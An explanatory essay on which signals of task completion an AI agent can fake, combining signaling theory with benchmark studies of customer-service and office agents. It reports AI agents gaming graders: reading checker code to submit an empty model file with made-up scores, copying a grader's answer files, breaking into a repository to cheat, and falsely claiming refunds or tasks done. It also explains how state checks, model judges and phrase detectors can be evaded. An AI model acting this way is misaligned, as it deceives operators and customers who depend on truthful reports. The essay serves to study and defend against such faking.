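# Which completion signals are hard for an AI agent to fake

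## What a completion signal is and how an agent can fake one

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment service. People hand agents whole tasks and rarely watch them work, so they judge the outcome by what the agent leaves behind, such as a closing message, a passing test, a changed database, a signed receipt or a photograph. A *completion signal* is any observable evidence that someone takes to show the task is complete. An agent can produce some completion signals without doing any work, while others are very hard to produce without doing the task. The theory that explains this difference comes mostly from economics and cryptography.

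### The traces of one refund

Suppose a shop asks an agent to refund a customer's $80 order. A successful refund leaves traces in at least six places.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who could alter it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closing message | The agent | The agent | Whether anything happened |
| Screenshot | The agent, from a page on the shop's system | The agent, by choosing the page and moment or editing the image | Whether the agent caused what the page shows |
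| Log entry | The agent's own software, or the shop's server | Anyone who can write to the log | Whether the request succeeded |
| Database record | The shop's system | Anyone who can write to the database | Whether money moved |
| Bank's confirmation | The bank or payment processor | The bank, or the agent if it passes the confirmation on | Whether the money has arrived |
| Customer's balance | The customer's bank | The customer's bank | Whether the shop refunded the right amount |

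The closing message is the weakest of these because the agent can write it whether or not the payment was made. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. Economists call this kind of message cheap talk, since it takes the same effort to write whether or not the refund exists.

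A database record is better evidence, but its strength depends on what the agent can write to. If the only way to create a refund record is to call the payment service, a refund record means the call happened. An agent that can also edit the database directly can add the record without sending the money. Screenshots have a subtler weakness, because the page may have looked the same before the agent started. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, therefore has a separate program check fresh screenshots and require visible evidence of a change.

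Later signals in the chain are stronger evidence but take longer to arrive. According to the payment processor Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, the reference number that banks assign to a card refund can take up to seven business days to appear, and the customer sees the credit about five to ten business days after the request. The refund can still fail, for instance if the customer has closed the account, and the money can then take up to 30 days to come back. Even the balance needs some interpretation, because when a shop refunds very soon after the charge, the original charge drops off the statement and no separate credit appears.

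Financial auditors have dealt with this sort of problem for much longer. In the United States they follow *AS 1105*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on audit evidence. It separates the relevance of evidence (how it bears on the claim being tested) from its reliability (where it came from and in what circumstances), and it ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence that comes only from inside the company. PCAOB's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* points out that the most relevant information may not be the most reliable. The agent's closing message, for example, answers exactly the question the shop is asking but has almost no reliability.

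Outside evidence can also lose its independence if it passes through the agent. A recent amendment, which PCAOB (2025) explained in a policy statement, requires auditors to evaluate external electronic information that they receive through the company under audit. A bank confirmation that the agent forwards deserves the same treatment, because the agent could have changed what the bank wrote. A digital signature helps only if someone other than the agent holds the key. *PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents, uses a separate signer because an agent that signs its own results can mark them however it likes.

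### Faking, honest error and the specification gap

The *grader* is whatever turns the evidence into a verdict of pass or fail. It can be a program that runs tests, another AI model that reads the agent's report, or a person, such as the shop owner who reads "refund processed" and closes the ticket.

*Faking* means producing the completion signal without doing the task it stands for. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a plain case. The task was to build a machine-learning model in five steps, from preparing the data to evaluating the result, and a checking program looked for a trained model file and a report with three quality scores. An agent running DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code and saw that the checker never opened the model file. The agent then made up three plausible scores, saved an empty file under the right name, and passed. Thaman caught the fake only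 because a separate grader, which the agent could not reach, recomputed the results on hidden data.

This definition deliberately leaves out intent. In its written reasoning in that run, the agent described the shortcut as prioritizing a valid submission under time pressure, and it is hard to say whether that amounts to deceit. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out intent, defining overclaiming as when an agent's final response reports work that its transcript shows it did not do, whatever the reason. The US standards agency NIST similarly argues that a test loses its validity when a model violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended.

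In an honest error, by contrast, the agent attempts the work, gets it wrong and does not notice. A database case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) looks like one, although the transcript is not enough to prove it. The task was to put the same indexes (lookup structures that speed up searches) on newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables. The agent wrote the code, two tests comparing the indexes passed, and it announced "All tasks complete." But for tables whose key already spanned several columns, the code exited before it reached the indexes. The agent had done real work to make the tests pass, but the tests did not cover those tables.

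It is not always clear whether an agent is faking a completion signal or is mistaken. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical environments, describes agents that report success after making no progress at all. Their behaviour fits either explanation: they may have misjudged the situation, or they may treat the report as a default way to exit. The difference matters when choosing a remedy. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second report that is rewarded only for honesty, and it misses misbehaviour mostly when the model was confused. The difference matters less when judging a signal, because if one agent can send it by mistake without doing the work, another can send it on purpose.

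The *specification gap* is the difference between what a signal shows and what the person wanted. Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses* defines "Refunded" to mean that Stripe has successfully initiated the refund, which doesn't guarantee that the money has reached the customer. A shop that sees this status has a genuine record from an independent party, but it wanted the customer to have the money. Waiting for the credit to appear on the customer's account narrows the gap but doesn't close it, since the credit could be for the wrong amount. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that some gap always remains, because every check is a proxy for what people want, and people often cannot say what they want until a counterexample exposes an omission.

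Whether a completion signal is fake can depend on what it is used for. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, separates grader gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the scoring, from solution contamination, where it finds the answer somewhere it should not have looked. For example, an agent might fix a software bug by copying the repair from a later version of the code. The passing test is accurate for the software's owner, because the bug is gone, but fake for a laboratory that wanted to measure the agent's skill at fixing bugs.

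### Why agents produce false signals

Training explains much of this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. The procedure's only information about the work is what the grader detects. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the grading instead of doing the intended task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) notes that when reward hacking succeeds during training, the training strengthens it.

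*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard programming problem on which an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the expected reward is 0.1 for honest work and 0.5 for hacking. Suppose the model starts out mostly honest and hacks in only 10 of 100 attempts. The 90 honest attempts yield about 9 passes and the 10 hacks about 5, so more than a third of the successes that training reinforces are hacks. That share rises as hacking becomes more common. Honest work has the higher expected reward when it passes more often than the hack does, so one would expect training to favor hacking mainly on hard tasks with weak graders.

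The same researchers deliberately created such a situation. They asked a model for sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words and used a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to print "(12)" after sentences that were not 12 words long.

Training can go wrong even when the grader isn't fooled, if the grader checks the wrong thing. *EnvOpt* (2026) records two attempts at delivering some audio clips. In both, the agent tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool refused. One agent admitted the failure, while the other claimed it had made the delivery. Both later got permission and delivered the clips. Both received full reward because the grader checked only where the clips ended up, so the reward did not favour the truthful report.

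Definitions of "reward hacking" vary. Thaman treats it as closely related to specification gaming, the broader habit of meeting an objective's literal terms without achieving its purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for training and "specification gaming" for models in use. For comparing completion signals, the wider sense of "reward hacking", which covers both stages, is enough.

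It is less certain how far habits from training explain false reports in everyday use. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay based mostly on experience with two of Anthropic's models, attributes the problem to poor incentives on tasks that are hard to grade. Its author had not seen those models lie in an obviously intentional way, and suspects a jumble of learned heuristics more than a plan. The problem is common, whatever its cause. When Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final response either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

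### How much access an agent has

An agent's *access* is what it can read, change or reach, from its own workspace up to the grader, the open network and outside parties. Security researchers normally specify this access before they call any evidence unforgeable. For example, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) concerns signed records of what agents have done. It assumes an adversary who controls the agent's software and can invent, alter, withhold or replay records, but cannot extract the signing key from the machine's security chip.

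The six levels below serve a similar purpose in comparing completion signals. They are a tool for this comparison, not an established scale.

1. **The agent sees only the task.** The grader looks at something the agent can affect only by acting on the task. The agent can still guess, or do nothing and hope that the desired state already holds.
2. **The agent writes the thing that the grader checks.** This covers closing messages, reports and any file whose contents the grader takes at face value.
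3. **The agent shares a machine with the grader.** It may be able to edit the tests or find the answers. In another of Thaman's runs, an agent running OpenAI's o3 listed the files in its task folder, came across the grader's precomputed answers and copied them.
4. **The agent knows the grader's source code.** It can then satisfy exactly what the program checks and skip the rest, as with the empty model file.
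5. **The agent reaches the wider network.** It can look up solutions or attack other machines, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.
6. **The agent can act on the outside party or sensor that reports.** It might trick a bank employee into confirming a payment, or stage the scene in front of a camera.

The levels are only roughly ordered. For example, an agent may know the source code of a public grader that runs on a machine it cannot touch, which puts it at level 4 without level 3. An agent's level also depends on the access it can obtain, not just the access its operators meant to give it. An agent that can break out of an isolated test machine has network access, even if the settings forbid it. With these caveats, a signal is best rated by the lowest level at which a capable agent could fake it.

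### What "structurally hard" means

A signal is *structurally hard* to fake when the difficulty comes from how the signal is produced, not from the agent's honesty or current lack of skill. One way to check is to imagine a more capable agent with the same access and no scruples. That agent could easily fake the closing message. It could also doctor a screenshot convincingly, even if today's agent botches the attempt. It could not fake the credit on the customer's account, because only the bank can write to its ledger and the agent still has no access to the bank.

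One reason to give an agent no credit for a good record is that the record is weak evidence of how the agent will behave when the grader can be fooled, which is when one would want to rely on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model that pursues the grader's approval and a model that pursues the intended goal behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They behave differently when the grader can be fooled.

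Structural hardness has several sources. A costly signal stays honest as long as an agent would lose more than it gains by faking it. Other signals depend on a physical cause that the agent cannot imitate, a party that it cannot influence, or mathematics that anyone can recheck. Each of these signals is hard to fake only up to some level of access. For example, the bank's ledger is hard for an agent at level 5 to fake, but much easier for an agent that can get into the bank. Structural hardness also does not narrow the specification gap, because a bank can truthfully and unforgeably confirm a refund to the wrong customer.

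## Job application letters: a costly signal that AI made cheap

Some signals are hard to fake only because faking them takes too much effort. A job application letter tailored to a specific job was one such signal until language models became widely available. It shows what happens to a signal that depends on effort when AI removes the effort, though it isn't a completion signal, since it comes before the work. Economists have measured how much employers valued such letters before and after language models became widely available.

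### Spence's two types of worker

Employers can't see in advance how productive an applicant will be, and asking doesn't help, because everyone would claim to be productive. Such a claim is cheap talk. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) notes that plain statements often work well enough but lose their credibility when people have an incentive to lie.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, proposed that education can show employers who is able when applicants' claims can't, even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able people find it easier. In an example from the lecture slides *Spence's Job Market Signaling Model*, less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. An amount *y* of education costs a less able worker *y* and an able worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

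An able worker gains from the education if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means *y\** < 2. A less able worker does better without it if 2 − *y\** < 1, which means *y\** > 1. Only the able workers send the signal when

1 < *y\** < 2.

If the employer asks for 1.5, for example, an able worker nets 1.25. A less able worker would net 0.5, less than the wage of 1 for people without the education. Every threshold in this range gives the employer the same information, so there are infinitely many equilibria, as the lecture notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009) point out. Higher thresholds only reduce what able workers net.

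AI's effect on such a signal depends on whose costs it lowers. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that the signal collapses if AI brings the cost for less able people down to the cost for able people. In the example, everyone would net 1.25 at a threshold of 1.5, so everyone would get the education. If AI instead halves both costs, some difference remains, and the employer can still separate the two types, but only by raising the threshold to between 2 and 4. Employers may not be able to raise the threshold for letters in this way, because a letter can only be so closely tailored to a job.

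### Handicaps, indices and the cost of a false signal

Biologists arrived at a similar idea from animal displays. Zahavi argued in 1975 that a display like the peacock's tail is credible because it is a handicap that only a fit male can bear. In Grafen's 1990 mathematical model, honest signaling is stable if the same display burdens a weaker male more than a stronger one, which is close to Spence's condition.

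The word "handicap" suggests that honest signalers have to waste something, but later work corrected this. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom showed in 2001 that honest signals can cost little or nothing, as long as sending them falsely costs more than it gains. Penn and Számadó (2020) went further and called the handicap principle an error, arguing that Grafen's model never supported the claim that waste keeps signals honest. In Spence's example, if the education were free for able workers but cost the less able more than 1, it would separate the two groups perfectly and nobody would bear a cost.

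*How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) describes a roughly similar signal among sparrows. Males carry a "status badge" that signals how well they fight. When other sparrows discover that a badge is misleading, they harass, fight or exclude its owner. The threat of this punishment, rather than the resources needed to grow a badge, deters bluffing.

Maynard Smith and Harper's *Animal Signals* (2003) uses "index" for a signal that an animal cannot fake because the signal's strength depends causally on the quality it indicates. An index therefore doesn't depend on deterrence. A tiger that scratches a tree as high as it can reach leaves an index of its size. (Spence used "index" differently, for a fixed attribute such as a person's sex.) The credit on a customer's bank account after a refund is close to an index, as long as only a transfer can put it there.

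The distinction matters for agents because a more skilled agent can usually produce a costly signal with less effort. Greater skill doesn't make an index easier to fake unless it also gives the agent a new way to cause the effect, such as access to the bank's ledger.

### A recommendation letter, with and without AI

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) uses a small game to show what happens when writing gets easier. A professor knows whether a student is strong or typical, while an employer knows only that the two are equally likely. The professor can write a weak letter at no cost or a strong letter at a cost of 4. If the student gets the job, the professor gains 10 for a strong student and 6 for a typical one. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 2 by hiring a typical one. A strong letter costs the professor the same for either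 student, but the professor gains more when a strong student is hired.

If a strong letter cost between 6 and 10, the professor would write one only for strong students, and the employer could trust it completely. At a cost of 4, the professor sometimes bluffs by writing one for a typical student. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the professor writes strong letters for all the strong students and half of the typical ones. Two-thirds of strong letters then describe strong students, so the employer expects 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0 from hiring and is indifferent between hiring and not hiring. The employer hires after two-thirds of strong letters, so the professor expects 6 × 2/3 − 4 = 0 from a bluff.

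Now suppose AI cuts the cost of a strong letter to 1. If the employer kept hiring at the same rate, a bluff would be worth 3, and every typical student would get a strong letter. Bluffing stops being attractive only when the hiring rate falls to 1/6.

| | Strong letter costs 4 | Strong letter costs 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of typical students who get a strong letter | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a strong letter describes a strong student | 2/3 | 2/3 |
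| Chance that the employer hires after a strong letter | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Professor's average payoff | 4/3 | 1/3 |

Strong letters are no less accurate than before, but the employer can act on them only a quarter as often, because acting on them more often would encourage more bluffs. The professor also ends up worse off, even though letters are easier to write. Immorlica and colleagues say this is because the professor can't commit to not using the AI. Whether strong letters are hard or easy to write, the game also has a second equilibrium, in which the employer ignores all letters and the professor never writes a strong one.

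### Tailored letters on Freelancer.com

The field evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a marketplace where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250 and attracted 2.7 million applications. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how well they fitted the job. A near-copy of another proposal by the same worker earned no points for tailoring.

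Click records also showed that before ChatGPT, workers took about a minute and a half on average between opening a job post and applying. That is not long, but a worker had to spend the time again on every application. Even this much information was useful to employers. In Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes and have trouble telling who is good.

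Before ChatGPT, the signal worked. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Among hired workers, each extra point went with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Much of this link ran through effort, since it weakened by about 41% once Galdin and Silbert accounted for the time workers had spent.

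In the data from late March 2024 onward, the equivalent price cut had fallen to $14.85, and the score no longer predicted success. Time spent still did, but employers could no longer infer it from the proposal. Freelancer.com had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Proposals from that tool scored 11.88 on average, compared with 5.16 for proposals before ChatGPT, and the tool's proposals tended to score lower when workers spent more time on them. Scores also became more spread out. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference.

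The evidence has important limits. It compares two periods, with no comparable group of jobs that AI left untouched, and other things changed too, such as the average number of applications per job, which more than doubled. Galdin and Silbert could see when workers used the platform's tool but not when they used ChatGPT elsewhere. But average scores were stable before ChatGPT and jumped just when the platform's tool arrived, even when each worker was compared only with themselves, so AI probably caused the rise. It is less clear why employers still gave some weight to tailoring after it had stopped predicting success. They may have been slow to adjust.

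Galdin and Silbert also simulated the market with no informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The model was fitted to data from before ChatGPT, so these figures estimate the effect of losing the signal completely, not what has happened on the platform.

AI doesn't always make such signals less informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then compared evaluators' judgments with the writers' known expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4–9% on average, because it tended to help less expert writers slightly more. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, it helped experts more, and evaluators became better at recognizing them. This fits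 Spence's model, in which the signal depends on the gap in effort between the two types, not on the total effort.

An applicant needs only the job post and a language model to fake a tailored letter. This takes very little access, level 2 on the scale above, because the applicant writes what the employer reads. Even a letter that took real effort left a wide specification gap. It was evidence of effort, and Galdin and Silbert estimate that its correlation with ability before ChatGPT was only 0.55.

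### Bug reports to curl

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, had a similar problem with reports of security flaws. In 2019 they started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. It paid out over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer. In earlier years more than 15% of reports were real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% amid a flood of low-quality AI-written reports.

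Unlike an employer reading a letter, curl's maintainers can check whether a report is true. But checking takes time, and Stenberg writes that bad reports carried "little to no penalty" for the people who sent them. The average payment was at least $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability, so an unchecked report with even a 5% chance of being real was worth about $50 to its sender, for perhaps a few minutes of work with an AI tool. Not all of these senders were dishonest, and Stenberg suspects AI had misled some of them too.

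The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg had considered charging a fee for each report but rejected the idea, partly because it would also keep out some people with genuine findings. A fee has the same drawback as a handicap, since honest senders bear it too. A deposit refunded for genuine reports would come closer to charging only for false ones, but it would still involve international payments, which Stenberg also wanted to avoid. The project already had a better filter for proposed code changes, because around 200 automated jobs test each one before a person has to spend time on it.

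The flood of bad reports then stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reports that almost every security report now used AI and that reports came in at about double the 2025 rate. Yet 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, the same share as before AI or slightly higher. The end of the payments may have driven away people who were only after money, and AI tools had probably become better at finding real flaws. The figures can't separate these explanations. In both periods, a well-written report was weak evidence of a real flaw, because AI could write one whether or not the flaw was real.

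### When honest work pays

The same reasoning applies to an agent that can either do a task or fake its completion. Unlike Spence's workers, who can't choose their ability, the agent chooses whether its signal will be true.

Let *R* be the reward when the grader accepts the task as complete, *W* the cost of doing the work and *F* the cost of faking it. Let *q* be the chance that the grader catches a fake and *P* the penalty for getting caught. If honest work always succeeds, it yields *R* − *W*. Faking yields (1 − *q*)*R* − *qP* − *F*, because the agent pays for the fake either way, gets the reward if it escapes detection and suffers the penalty if it doesn't. Honest work is at least as good when

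*W* ≤ *F* + *q*(*R* + *P*).

In other words, the effort saved by faking must not exceed the agent's expected loss from getting caught. Suppose *R* = 10, *W* = 4, *F* = 1 and *P* = 0. Honest work yields 6. If the grader catches 20% of fakes, faking yields 8 − 1 = 7 and is the better choice. If it catches 40%, faking yields 6 − 1 = 5 and honest work is better. The two are equal at 30%.

Tailored letters fail this condition once AI can write them. Faking one takes almost no effort, and employers on Freelancer.com cannot see which workers used the writing tool, so *F* and *q* are both close to zero. Any real effort then exceeds the condition's limit.

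Harder tasks need stronger checks. If honest work succeeds only half the time, it yields 5 − 4 = 1, and faking yields more until the grader catches 80% of fakes. If the task is impossible, the agent can only fake or do nothing, and doing nothing yields 0. Faking still yields 5 when the grader catches 40% of fakes, and it beats doing nothing until the grader catches 90%. A check that keeps an agent honest on ordinary tasks can therefore fail badly when a task has no honest solution.

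A large enough penalty would also work. At a 40% detection rate, the agent gains nothing by faking an impossible task once the penalty reaches 12.5. Another option is to reward the agent for admitting that it can't do a task. If an admission earned 5.5, the agent would admit failure on the impossible task rather than fake it for 5, and it would still do the possible task, because honest work yields 6. The margin is narrow, because a reward above 6 would lead the agent to give up on tasks it could do.

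### What "cost" means for a trained model

One might object that none of this applies to a trained model, because it has nothing like a worker's fatigue or a peacock's heavy tail. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that mental effort works as a signal partly because each person has one brain with limited attention, so effort spent on one thing isn't available for another. A company, however, can run thousands of copies of a model at once. In the framework of Immorlica and colleagues, the user bears the cost of consulting an AI, and the AI's payoff doesn't depend on what happens in the outside world afterwards.

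Signaling theory doesn't require the signaler to suffer hardship, so it can apply to a model that may not suffer any. Peacocks don't weigh the burden of their tails, but natural selection still acts on it, because males that can't bear the burden leave fewer offspring. Training can play a similar role for a model. A burden influences the model's behavior if it reduces the reward that training reinforces, or the chance of getting it.

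The number of steps is the simplest cost in this sense. If an agent is allowed 100 actions and the honest solution takes 150, the agent can't finish it, while a fake may take only five. Time limits and rewards for short solutions have a similar effect. The operator pays for computing power, so it is a cost for the model only if it limits what the agent can do or if the training reward takes it into account.

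A fake can also be hard to produce because training is unlikely to find it. Training can reinforce only what the model tries. If a trick turns up once in 100,000 attempts and the model attempts the task 1,000 times, training will probably never reward the trick. But this protection is less durable than the difficulty of growing a peacock's tail, because every peacock has to grow its own, while a model that has learned a trick can repeat it with very little effort, and so can all its copies. A more capable model might also work out the trick by reasoning about the grader, without stumbling on it first. The theory doesn't predict how soon this will happen.

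Penalties have limits too. During training, giving low scores to the fakes a grader catches makes those fakes rarer, but may also favor fakes the grader misses. After training, a penalty has no effect on the model unless its developer trains it further or the agent considers the penalty when deciding what to do. Marsili describes reputational risk as a key reason people communicate truthfully. When an agent makes false reports, much of the reputational damage falls on the company behind it, which can respond only by changing the model or how people use it.

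Cost is therefore a weak basis for trusting an agent's signals. The task largely determines the cost of honest work, and the cost of faking tends to fall as models improve. The person who designs the check has more control over how often it catches a fake than over either cost. In the example above, an agent that can fake at no cost and faces no penalty has reason to do the work only if the grader catches at least 40% of fakes.

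## Customer-service and office tasks: the agent's report against the record

An agent asked to change a booking or pay an invoice usually ends by reporting that it has done so. It can write that report without having done the task, so a careful grader looks for other evidence. A *state check* compares the affected system's actual state with the state the task should have produced. Researchers who have both the agents' reports and the state-check results can count how often the two disagree.

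### How τ²-bench checks the database

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, simulated the customer service of an airline, an online shop and a phone company. The shop has 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and a language model plays the customer. A typical shop task goes like this:

1. The customer model receives a scenario, such as wanting to return two of the three items in an order.
2. The agent talks to the customer and uses tools to look up and change records. It also has to follow a written company policy.
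3. After the conversation, a program compares the database with a goal state that the designers wrote in advance.
4. A separate check looks at whether the agent told the customer everything essential.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the benchmark, used the same database comparison. *MAD-OPD* (2026), which used τ²-bench to test a training method, states that the match must be exact. An agent that returns only one item, or all three, therefore fails regardless of what it tells the customer. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that an agent must pass both the database check and the communication check in the airline and retail tasks.

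The telecom tasks work differently because the customer controls part of the system. The simulated customer has a phone and can, for example, read its status bar or turn off airplane mode. The grader tests specific conditions, such as whether the phone has service, instead of comparing whole databases. Barres and colleagues built each task from small faults and confirmed that the conditions fail until someone has made every repair. Without this precaution, an agent can get credit for doing nothing. *EnvOpt* describes an automatically generated permit task in which an agent that made no tool calls earned a reward of 0.2, because a record that existed from the start satisfied part of the check.

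An agent in τ²-bench can't fake the database check with its tools, because they only let it change the database through operations such as a return or a cancellation, and carrying out the right ones is the task. To fake the result, it would have to write to the database directly or tamper with the comparison, which takes level 3 access on the scale above.

Real companies may have less protection, since an agent with a general tool for editing records needs only level 2. A real record also represents money or goods outside the database, while a simulated refund is only a record.

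### How AppWorld checks a payment request

AppWorld is a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, such as email, payments and music. Agents operate the apps through APIs, the interfaces that let programs send each other commands. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes a task in which the agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The benchmark's own solution sends a request to three coworkers.

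After the run, tests check which database tables changed and whether any existing payment request was edited or deleted. They then match each new request to the expected amount for its recipient. The agent can take any steps that lead to the expected changes.

Abrich took correct solutions to 48 AppWorld tasks and deliberately broke them. In 168 of the resulting runs, some of the work was missing or a value was wrong, and some of these runs reported success without writing anything. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168. The tests were therefore good at checking whether the requested work was done, though they were worse at detecting unrequested changes.

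State checks can also fail an agent unfairly. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a database task whose detailed instructions lead to nine employees but whose last sentence gives the number as ten. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, reviewed the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected about a third as broken. In four of them, the grader waited for simulated events that the software never triggered. τ²-bench has had faulty tasks too, and the release that *MAD-OPD* used included more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks.

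### How often agents falsely report success

Advani compared agents' closing messages with τ²-bench's verdicts in 9,876 runs from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 of these runs. Advani counted a failure as a *false success* if the closing message contained phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" and no admission of failure. A human reader checked a sample of 200 messages and agreed with this automatic sorting 91.5% of the time.

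| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failures | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| False success, share of failures | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Honest failure, share of failures | 38% | 28% | 79% |
| Unclear, share of failures | 17% | 24% | 18% |

The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

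These figures give a rough upper limit on how often an agent's claim of success is true. There were 8,146 successful runs and 616 false successes, so if every successful run ended with a clear claim of success, 93% of all such claims would be true. The success rate for all runs was 82%. The closing message therefore helps the customer judge whether a run succeeded, but only because these agents often admit failure instead of always claiming success.

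When an AppWorld agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" in a status field. Advani examined four agent designs, and two of them never wrote "fail" in any of the 2,602 runs in which they reported a status. The other two sometimes did, but they still wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs in which they reported a status. The models behind these agents, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

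### Why telecom may be different

Telecom had only 15 false successes among 442 failures, possibly because the customer can look at the phone and object if it still doesn't work, while the simulated airline customer can't look up the booking. If that is the reason, companies could discourage false reports by letting customers see the result. This might not make agents more honest, though. An objection could keep the agent working until it has fixed the phone, and agents did fail less often in telecom (11% of runs, compared with 22% in the other two domains).

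Advani presents the contrast as an observation, not as proof of a cause, and there are several other explanations. Repairing a phone connection is a different kind of task from changing a booking, and τ²-bench grades it by specific conditions rather than an exact match. Barres and colleagues also found that the simulated customers made mistakes that prevented success in only 6% of telecom conversations, compared with 13% in airline and 12% in retail. If a confused customer asks for the wrong change, and the agent makes it and truthfully reports it, Advani's method counts a false success.

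The phrases Advani searched for may matter too. Several refer to refunds, bookings and orders, so the search may have missed some false claims about phones. A better test would run the same tasks twice and change only whether the customer can see the result.

### Why model judges did poorly

A state check requires having the right answer in advance, and a company serving real customers usually doesn't have it. A common substitute is a *model judge*, a second language model that reads the record of the run and decides whether the agent succeeded.

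Advani tested five judges on 295 τ²-bench runs and measured their performance by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The best result across all judges and prompts was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Confident wording misled the judges. They rated failed runs about 0.3 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. But wording can't be the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got its 0.64 when Advani removed the closing message, and no judge exceeded 0.61 when Advani removed everything the agent had written to the customer. A full description of the task, including the expected actions, didn't help much either. The judges apparently had the information they needed but were bad at comparing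 it with what the agent did. Some of their apparent mistakes may also have come from broken tasks or confused customers.

On AppWorld, the best AUROC was only 0.54, but this is weak evidence that models can't recognize failed tasks. The judges saw little more than the names of the API calls. Every run in the test had failed, with half of the agents reporting success and half admitting failure. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, so the right answer was always no. A judge that recognized every failure with equal confidence would have scored 0.5.

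A simple program that detected false reports by looking for telltale words did better than the judges on τ²-bench, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. But its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It had learned how current agents phrase false reports in a particular setting. An agent could avoid detection by changing its phrasing, so the program doesn't make completion structurally hard to fake.

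Designers can also limit what a model judge decides. In ThinkingBox, a testing system from Microsoft, fixed rules check the records, and a model answers only narrow questions about the conversation, such as whether the agent said that a room preference was not guaranteed. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* gives the model a larger role. Because realistic test databases are expensive to build, a language model infers what state the system would be in, and the grader compares that with the expected state. This resembles a state check, but the verdict can still be wrong if the model misunderstands the run.

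### Work that leaves no trace

A state check can't show that an agent did its work if the work leaves the state unchanged. *Beyond Approved Actions* examined 206 tasks that involve writing to a database and found nine that end with no net change. Reading is a more common case. A contract looks the same whether or not the agent has read it.

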